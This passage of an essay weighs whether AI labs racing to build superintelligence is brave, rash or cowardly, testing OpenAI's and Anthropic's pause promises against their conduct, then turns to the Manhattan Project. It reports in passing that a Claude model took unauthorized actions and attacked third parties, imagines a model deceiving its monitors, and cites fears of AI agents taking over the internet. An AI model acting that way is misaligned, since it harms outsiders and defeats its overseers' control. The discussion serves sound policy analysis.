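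Signing took little courage at a company that supported the letter, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously, so some of them may have thought signing was risky.

The letter was not binding, but it may have changed what the labs expect of one another. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, and in both China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that expectations alone can determine whether firms race.

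Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, welcomed the letter but thought it far too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need "the option to stop". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought far fewer people would have signed it. He is probably right, but the mild wording let people sign and go on working exactly as before.

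In an earlier statement, from 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. When the Center for AI Safety described the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

Campaigners for a limit faced a hostile federal government. In early September the Trump administration won support from the G20 countries for guidelines that favour light regulation of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. But that month the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

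A bad limit could do harm. Luke Drago, who signed the letter from the AI company Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands, and that a mechanism invented during a crisis is likely to be a bad one. These risks are a reason to start designing a mechanism early, but they don't excuse a company that asks for a law in general terms and then opposes each particular bill.

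### Promising to stop if rivals do

Without waiting for a law, a lab could promise to stop work on models above a certain level if two or three named competitors did the same and inspectors could confirm it. The promise might end the race if those competitors had been waiting for the same assurance, and the lab would give up nothing if they kept going.

This makes the promise one of the least demanding options for a lab that says it is building because of its rivals' conduct. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

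*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, links such pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous is much harder. Companies would also need some way to check on one another. By September 2026 AI companies had discussed auditing each other, though competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to.

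A lab has to choose carefully which rivals to name in its promise. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said of the July letter that "we can't do this unless everyone does". If a promise depends on everyone, a single refusal releases all the others. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing from the letter's signatories. A more useful promise would name only the labs close enough to take the lead, and accept that the rest might catch up a little.

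### Stopping alone

Carlsmith thinks the time may come for Anthropic to drop out of the race. He suggests that it could then campaign for restraint, or do alignment research and give the results away. He does not say what conditions would show that the time had come, and a reader asked him for them.

Another reader wondered whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. As that reader understood it, a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and then the board. So a leader who wants to be able to stop has to protect that option well before she needs it.

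A company that stops alone removes the danger from its own systems, but if Gan's main scenario is right, it only partly slows its rivals. Stopping makes most sense when the lab's own next model is the most likely cause of a catastrophe, perhaps because the lab is far ahead or has found a warning sign that its rivals haven't seen. Governments would also find it hard to dismiss a warning from a company that had just given up its main source of income.

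A unilateral pause can be temporary. A lab with a six-month lead could stop for five months and still be in front, provided its rivals didn't speed up. A lab that says it wants the lead to have time to be careful should be willing to use it this way. The sixth check covers the delays Anthropic has made.

### Comparing the options

Each of these courses can be brave, rash or cowardly, depending on the facts and on why someone takes it.

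| Option | Brave if | Rash if | Cowardly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to join | She gives up work she wanted and takes on the problem elsewhere | She feels sure, without evidence, that governments will act in time | She mainly wants to avoid blame |
| Resigning and speaking out | She pays a price to tell people something they need to know | She throws away real influence over claims she can't support | She slips away before things go wrong |
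| Staying to do safety work | She tells managers what they don't want to hear, and knows what would make her leave | She assumes that her team will find a solution in time | She keeps quiet to keep her place |
| Building behind the frontier | The company could lead and accepts a smaller business | It follows so closely that it drives the leader on | It lets others run the risks, then sells the same thing |
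| Campaigning for a limit | It backs a rule that would soon cost it money | It backs a hasty rule that hands AI to a few people | It treats the lack of a law as a reason to change nothing |
| Promising to stop if rivals do | It names the rivals that matter and accepts losing ground to others | It takes their word without inspection | It sets a condition that nobody can meet |
| Stopping alone | It gives up a lead because its next system is too dangerous | It closes in a panic, and its staff scatter to careless rivals | It just wants someone else's name on the disaster |

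Most of these options can be combined. A company can campaign for a law, offer its rivals a conditional promise and build a little behind the frontier at the same time. Campaigning and making the promise require so little sacrifice up front that a lab that has done neither can hardly claim it had no choice but to race. For an individual, the case for leaving is stronger if her work makes models more capable, and weaker if she can show that her research makes them safer.

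### Working with the labs or against them

People who fear AI have argued for years about whether to help the labs or fight them. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists belonging to one friendly "fossil fuel community". He wrote that AI safety worked like that, because its supporters had founded the leading AI companies and many supporters worked at them.

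Alexander defended the arrangement, with some embarrassment. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm the ones capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Safety researchers would also lose their funding, their access to the newest models and the goodwill of other AI researchers. He called the argument for opposing the companies "pretty slim", though he was open to regulation, even rules that favoured big firms.

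He admitted that his dates were made up, and much depends on them. Four extra years might not make up for a less careful developer winning, but he thought thirty might bring a revolution in safety research.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, took the other side that December in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". She objected that people who expected AI to be catastrophic had hardly considered slowing its development, and often called that impossible without having tried. She pointed out that societies have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. She also doubted that AI was an ordinary arms race. If whoever builds it first is likely to lose control of it, each side has a selfish reason to go slowly.

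Events since 2022 partly support both of them. The companies that Alexander wanted to keep in front have mostly stayed there, and the insiders he wanted to stay on good terms with later produced the July letter and the replies to Coxon. But those insiders now say that they have no adequate plan. Alexander's division between careful and careless companies is also less clear now, since the chief scientist of Meta, formerly Facebook, signed the letter.

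Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the choice between careful and careless builders. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it. If that is right, u and p from the first check are both close to 1. The world gains nothing if a careful lab wins, and Alexander's three dates are all dates for the same disaster. Soares wants an international ban, as The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025) reports.

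Few people in the labs are as certain of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares, but a person can want a halt without being certain. Carlsmith isn't certain, yet he wants nobody to build superintelligence for now, and he says so while working at Anthropic. His position seems more sensible than supporting or opposing the labs on everything, because someone can help a company with its safety research and still oppose its speed.

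### Cowardice in refusing and in racing

Each side in this argument can accuse the other of cowardice. A person who could do useful safety research may turn it down because she would hate to defend the job to her friends. If AI then arrives safely, she benefits from the work of people she looked down on, and if it doesn't, she can say she had no part in it. Critics are right to call this a kind of flight, because she protects herself from blame while others face the problem.

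Racing can also be cowardly. Aristotle calls the coward "a despairing sort of person", because he fears everything. Some people who say that nobody can stop AI have examined the prospects for an agreement and found them poor, but others may have given up hope without looking. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. Chang Sun, who works at OpenAI, commented on the July letter that when every lab and country moves as fast as possible "out of fear of what other actors will do", each of them is tempted to trade safety for speed. A founder who can't bear to be left behind may look bold because she is running towards the danger, but she fears irrelevance more.

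Someone who refuses to build frontier AI shows her motive mainly by what she does next. If she spends the following years on safety research, law or persuasion, for less money than a lab would have paid her, she was not avoiding the problem. She should also be able to answer the claim that her absence makes things worse, and to say what would change her mind. If she replies only that she wants no part of it, the charge of cowardice has some force.

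For a lab, the best evidence of its motives is how its pace responds to its rivals. A company that races only because a careless rival is close behind should test for longer when its lead grows. If it hurries just as much when it is ahead as when it is behind, the rival was not its reason for racing. A company that races for this reason should also want to know how close the rival is, and should slow down if it learns that the rival is further back than it thought.

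An outsider could also ask whether the lab would accept a verified halt that left it in second place. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe would get most of what it wants from such a deal, since nobody would be building the dangerous system, whereas one that mainly fears being left behind would find reasons to delay a halt until it was in the lead.

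## Sixth check: what did the labs do when restraint became costly?

Any lab can say that it would accept second place for the sake of safety. A lab that means it and a lab that doesn't will sound the same until a safety rule delays a model worth billions of dollars, just as Aristotle's rash man sounds brave until the battle starts. What a lab does when restraint becomes expensive is therefore the best evidence of its character that outsiders can get.

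That evidence needs careful reading, because a company may make a sacrifice to win over customers or regulators, and it may drop a promise because it was foolish. It helps to ask first whether the promise could have bound anyone.

### What makes a good stopping rule

Drug companies face a smaller version of the labs' problem. A company that has spent heavily on a drug is badly placed to judge whether it is killing people. So before a large trial, researchers usually write down which results would end it, and a committee of outside experts reviews the data as they come in. In December 2006, such a committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, stopped the trial within a day.

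A good stopping rule for AI would work in much the same way. The lab would state a trigger that people can observe, such as a failed test, before anyone knows whether the next model will pass. Someone outside the company would see the evidence and could say publicly that the lab had to stop. And the lab would accept in advance what it would lose by stopping, whether that was six months of sales or its place among the leading labs. A rule that lapses when a rival pulls ahead does not meet this last condition, because falling behind rivals is the main loss from stopping.

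Rules sometimes measure the wrong thing, so a lab also needs a way to change them. It should make any change well before the rule would constrain the lab. A change made in the week of a product launch looks like an attempt to evade the rule, even when the reasons for it are good.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

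OpenAI was offering to give up the race, which is about as large a sacrifice as it could make. The trigger is much weaker, because OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to building AGI, and it named nobody outside to check. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close before OpenAI does. OpenAI never has to stand aside if it keeps level with its rivals, so the clause gives it a reason to race hard, which is the opposite of the clause's purpose.

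In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and had not announced that it would stand aside for anyone. Yet its chief scientist had signed the July letter, which stated that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Fortune (2026) described two leading labs as competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they might lose customers.

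A defender can call OpenAI's conduct prudent. The Charter seems to have been written for a case where one project is well ahead of the rest, but several companies are now within months of one another, and if OpenAI stood aside for one, it might just lose customers to the others. Joining forces would also concentrate a great deal of power in the two best-known labs, and competition authorities might forbid it. A critic will see OpenAI as closer to the rash coward, because it made the offer when it was a nonprofit with no products to lose and has not acted on it now that it has a large business.

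The critic can't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the trigger is too vague for anyone to prove that a rival has met it. But OpenAI could easily say which rivals it considers safety-conscious and how it would recognise that one of them was close to building AGI. Until it does, the promise is poor evidence of courage.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to dangerous capabilities. The revised version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and say so publicly. This is consistent with the Charter, which covers a rival that is ahead and careful, not one that is careless. In practice, though, a company in a race will find it easier to believe that its rivals are careless than careful.

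### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more detailed. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which researches the industry, said the pledge meant that if the company thought its tools had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

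This was a fairly good stopping rule. Anthropic published the triggers and accepted a disadvantage, though it ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. It also allowed itself exceptions. The 2023 version let it loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

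Anthropic also adjusted its rules as they began to constrain it. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says the longer interval avoids rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

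Anthropic gave plausible reasons. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards on a public model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. But each of these changes made the policy easier to comply with, and the last came little more than a week before the company had to comply.

### Version 3.0 and the reason for it

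On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". It rewrote the policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now lists as an industry recommendation that developers of the most dangerous models should make a strong argument that those models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

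Its reason is that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company is using the "better us than them" argument, originally a reason to start building, to justify not stopping.

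The reason has some force, because in Gan's main scenario, described under the first check, restraint by one lab only partly slows its rivals. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and they had promised nothing then either. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". By 2026, governments and most competitors had still not adopted a binding rule of the same kind, and Anthropic's models had come much closer to the point where its own rule might have stopped it.

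Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company had weakened one of its cornerstone pledges. A defender would call the change prudent and honest, since Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, explained why, and did so before it had to act on it. That is better than keeping a promise while planning to ignore it.

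Anthropic can't easily escape both charges, however. If a lone pause would make the world less safe, the company was rash to promise one in 2023 without working out what keeping that promise would involve. If a lone pause would have helped, the company gave way in 2026. Either way, it has made its later promises harder to believe.

Some of what replaced the pledge is an improvement. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to admit when those risks are significant, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It may sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers create the danger anyway, but it then has to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the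 board and the trust that protects Anthropic's mission both have to approve the report. These requirements resemble the questions suggested under the second check for telling a reason from an excuse.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
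| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match their level of safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The appendix does not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several labs are equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe, so neither promise to delay would apply. Safety-minded labs describe this same situation when they explain why they have to build.

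The burden of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic has to hold back only if the evidence is clear or strong, so it may continue if the evidence is mixed. The term "highly capable" sets a high bar too. In February the term meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

By July the definition was more complicated. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.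 It admits that this has been hard to define. That is a fair excuse for changing the wording, but it is also a reason not to rely on the threshold.

After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit. In the appendix, the company now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations that the three promises don't cover, but does not commit to doing so.

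The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. The reviewers need the trust's approval and can't have a financial interest in the company. They can publish their criticisms but can't block a model. Under the current policy, the company tells outsiders more about the danger than under the 2023 policy, but commits to doing less when the danger is serious.

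### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic slowed down on its own within a year of dropping its promise to pause alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped work in some training environments after that summer's incidents, to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed systems in which it tests models. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. A defender would call this the right response to a newly visible danger. A critic could answer that almost any company would do the same after its product had attacked third parties, so the episode reveals little about Anthropic's character.

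In September Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. They had begun work by the end of November. They can supply the outside check that the 2023 pledge lacked. Inviting them in is mildly brave, because they may find something embarrassing, but Karpf's objection that Anthropic could send them away still applies. The company will face a harder test when they report something it would rather keep quiet.

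Anthropic gave up more under the measures in Amodei's November essay. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited its own use of one model until it had done more tests.

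Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next.

The 14-day wait is the most precise of these rules. It has a clear start and a fixed length, and the embedded evaluators could easily check it. But Anthropic decides which models count, and it calls the wait an experiment, so it can drop the rule at any time. The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice with a vaguer standard. Amodei writes that the next generation of models requires "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company then had, and that the delay will last longer if he is not satisfied by January. Unless Anthropic publishes the standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the delay ended because the company met it.

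A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that reproduces the announcement, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the company were using the delay as cover, an employee would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators could settle the matter by reporting the original schedule.

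### How six weeks can cost a lot and change little

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group from the first check, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting period has a larger effect if Anthropic applies it to every new model while AI is speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much it would delay superintelligence.

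| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All of these figures are rough because they come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed. The effects are small mainly because a lab's researchers keep working with the best AI model they already have while the lab waits. Suppose the new model would have made them 6% faster (an invented figure). In six weeks with the old model, they would do work that would have taken 42 ÷ 1.06, or about 39.6 days, with the new one, so the six-week wait would set them back about 2.4 days. Amodei notes that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make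 up some of the delay, though far from all of it.

The commercial cost depends instead on how far ahead the company is. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead. Business customers may switch to a rival's newer model, and more than 100 skilled people will no longer be making Anthropic's products more powerful. So the delay can be expensive for the company while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

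The two to three days also don't measure what the delay was mainly meant to achieve, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If the extra staff find a serious flaw, the six weeks could be very worthwhile. But if safety work needs years, as Lifland thinks, six weeks won't be nearly enough.

Investors did not seem to think the delay would cost Anthropic much. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, having fallen below their offering price the week before. One morning's trading proves little. Investors may have liked the plan for regulation, or thought that the delay would hardly matter. But the rise weakens any claim that the company made a large sacrifice. The timing also made the pause less of a sacrifice, because Anthropic had released its two newest models on 9 November, three weeks before it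 announced the pause.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. Mowshowitz's description seems to fit the mixed evidence.

A defender can read the November measures as courage, because Anthropic held back eleven days after selling shares to the public, when no accident had forced it to and no law required its rivals to do the same. A more cautious defender would call the measures prudent, because the company slowed about as much as it could without losing its influence, and tried out a method it wants governments to require. Lifland, who thinks the measures don't go far enough, also sees value in practising the waiting period.

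Critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he needs to stop. Amodei's own statements give this criticism some weight. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to twelve months, between about March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January. A person who believes this and slows down by a few weeks may be too confident despite being very afraid.

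The gap between what Amodei asks of governments and what Anthropic does alone can support either reading. He wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his company's. If a long wait by one lab would mainly help its rivals, the difference is reasonable. It also means that Anthropic has set its restraint partly by what its competitors do, so its conduct is better evidence of how much restraint it can exercise without falling behind than of how much the danger requires. The November measures are real restraint and count against the charge that the company's concern is only talk, but they don't yet show that it would give up its place at the front.

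### "We would stop"

Anthropic's broadest statement about stopping used to be its 2023 pledge, which required it to pause if its own safeguards fell behind its models. That has been replaced by Amodei's promise that "we would stop" if the company ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, which sets a much higher bar for stopping.

A lab could be convinced that safe AI is possible and also know that it isn't on course to build it. So Amodei can be right that safe AI is possible even though Hubinger, his head of alignment, doubts that the company is on track. A surgeon who doesn't know how to perform an operation shouldn't attempt it just because she believes that somebody could.

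Amodei's wording fits the reasoning in version 3.0. If nobody can build superintelligence safely, a careful lab gains nothing by building it first, so it has little reason to stay in the race. If safety is possible but difficult, a careful lab might still do better than a careless one. But a developer most needs a rule for stopping when it faces hard problems that might be solvable with more time, and his statement doesn't cover that case.

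The statement also leaves the decision to "we", which in practice means the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board above them. Amodei is a billionaire whose wealth depends largely on the company, and people with so much at stake find it hard to judge such questions fairly, for the reasons given in the fourth check. Since November Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who put $81 billion into its record share offering. This doesn't make the statement insincere, but the people who would have to conclude that the company's main project was hopeless have the most to lose from that conclusion.

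Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind. No experiment could show that safe AI is impossible, since researchers can always hope that the next method will work. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% can both still say that AI can be built safely. A defender would reply that no list of tests can anticipate every danger, and that a leader who said exactly what would make him stop might stop for the wrong reason or miss the right one. That is a good argument for keeping some discretion, but it doesn't explain why there should be no fixed condition for stopping.

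A more useful statement would name results that require a halt. For example, Anthropic could promise not to train a stronger model if its current one deliberately deceived its monitors in a serious case and researchers could not explain why within three months. The embedded evaluators could decide whether this had happened and publish their decision. Anthropic could also agree to stay stopped even if OpenAI took the lead. Such a rule would sometimes stop the company unnecessarily, just as medical trials sometimes end early because of chance results.

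The decision due in January poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment still fall short. This time, a rival may be about to release something better. Before then, the company could publish the standard the next model has to meet and ask the evaluators whether the model meets it.

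## The checks applied to a known outcome: the atomic bomb scientists

Nobody knows yet how the AI labs' bet will turn out. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs made much the same bet because they feared that Nazi Germany would otherwise get the weapon first, and we now know that Germany never came close. It would be unfair to blame someone who joined in 1941 for not knowing what Allied soldiers found in 1944, so the verdict on each scientist depends on when they made the bet.

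### From Einstein's letter to the Soviet bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in the United States, drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that research might lead to very powerful bombs. Albert Einstein helped revise the letter and signed it on 2 August 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, Einstein added that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that its physicists were studying the metal. Roosevelt responded with a committee and $6,000 for research. The full industrial effort began only on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

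Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had meanwhile worked out that a "super-bomb" was feasible. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) told the British government that the blast would destroy life over a wide area, probably the centre of a big city. They argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted production to start quickly, even if Britain never meant to attack with it. The Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo* (2022) quotes their warning that the bomb would probably kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

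The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, later sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. In December 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

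Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating it on a desert or a barren island first. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused detailed terms of surrender. Truman probably never saw the petition. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, helped by the American design it had received from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos.

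### The German danger

The first check is whether the danger would have come anyway and whether joining reduced it. In 1941 it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Germans had discovered fission, Werner Heisenberg was still working in Germany, and many of the émigrés had seen Nazism at first hand. Some people thought Germany might be two years ahead.

The fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls the German effort paltry and denies that there was a true race (*Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, 2016). The Germans knew much of the same science but judged that a bomb wasn't worth the risk and expense. In the first check, q is the chance that others would build the system anyway. It was close to zero for the length of the war, so there was no rival's bomb to forestall. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail,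 "I would have never lifted a finger" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). He could not have known this in 1939, so his regret doesn't make him rash.

The scientists' fear of Germany was better founded than their confidence that the bomb would serve only as a deterrent. Frisch and Peierls had deterrence in mind, as did Rotblat, who says in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he worked on the bomb "in order that it should not be used". But none of them would decide how to use it. On 5 May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed a first target and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. One reason was that the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. When Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target*, asked surviving scientists about this discussion, Hans Bethe, who had led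 the theorists at Los Alamos, was "amazed". The discussion was speculative, and secrecy kept it from the scientists, but they could have asked at the start who would choose the target. On Pears's account, someone who judges an enemy correctly but overestimates his own control is partly rash.

The scientists' work also affected a rival they had thought less about, the Soviet Union. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), the Chicago group predicted that without an international agreement an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet test came four years later, in 1949. American intelligence had expected it in 1953 at the earliest, according to Houghton's dissertation.

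Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, so they would probably have built a bomb eventually. But the Allied project proved that a bomb could be built, gave Stalin a reason to hurry, and employed the man who passed him the design. The scientists had joined to beat Germany, which wasn't racing to build a bomb, and they helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

### Replaceable one at a time

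The second check is whether "someone else would do it" removes responsibility. Rotblat thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to forget it. The Independent quotes his 1985 account: "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice". That fear stopped being a reason to build once there was no German bomb to deter.

Rotblat was easy to replace. Philosophy of Science Portal's *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008) reports that he contributed little at Los Alamos and complained of having nothing to do. His departure didn't delay the bomb. But the scientists as a group were much harder to replace. Wellerstein points out that a delay of a few months would have left the United States without a bomb to use before the war ended. If several dozen leading scientists had left with Rotblat, the delay might well have been that long. Yet each of them, like Glover's bandits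 with their single beans, could truthfully say that leaving alone would change almost nothing.

### Who knew, and who agreed

On the third check, the physicists were working on the wartime orders of an elected government, which the AI labs are not. But hardly any elected officials knew about the project, and when Truman, then a senator, wanted to investigate it in 1944, the War Department wouldn't let him. The people of Hiroshima had not agreed to it either.

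Franck and colleagues took this problem seriously. They described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". The United States had large stocks of poison gas, but polls showed that the public opposed using it even to win the Pacific war sooner, so they argued that nobody could assume Americans would approve of the bomb. They wanted the government to consider opinion at home and abroad before deciding. This was less than asking for consent, but more than most of the project's leaders were willing to do.

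### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

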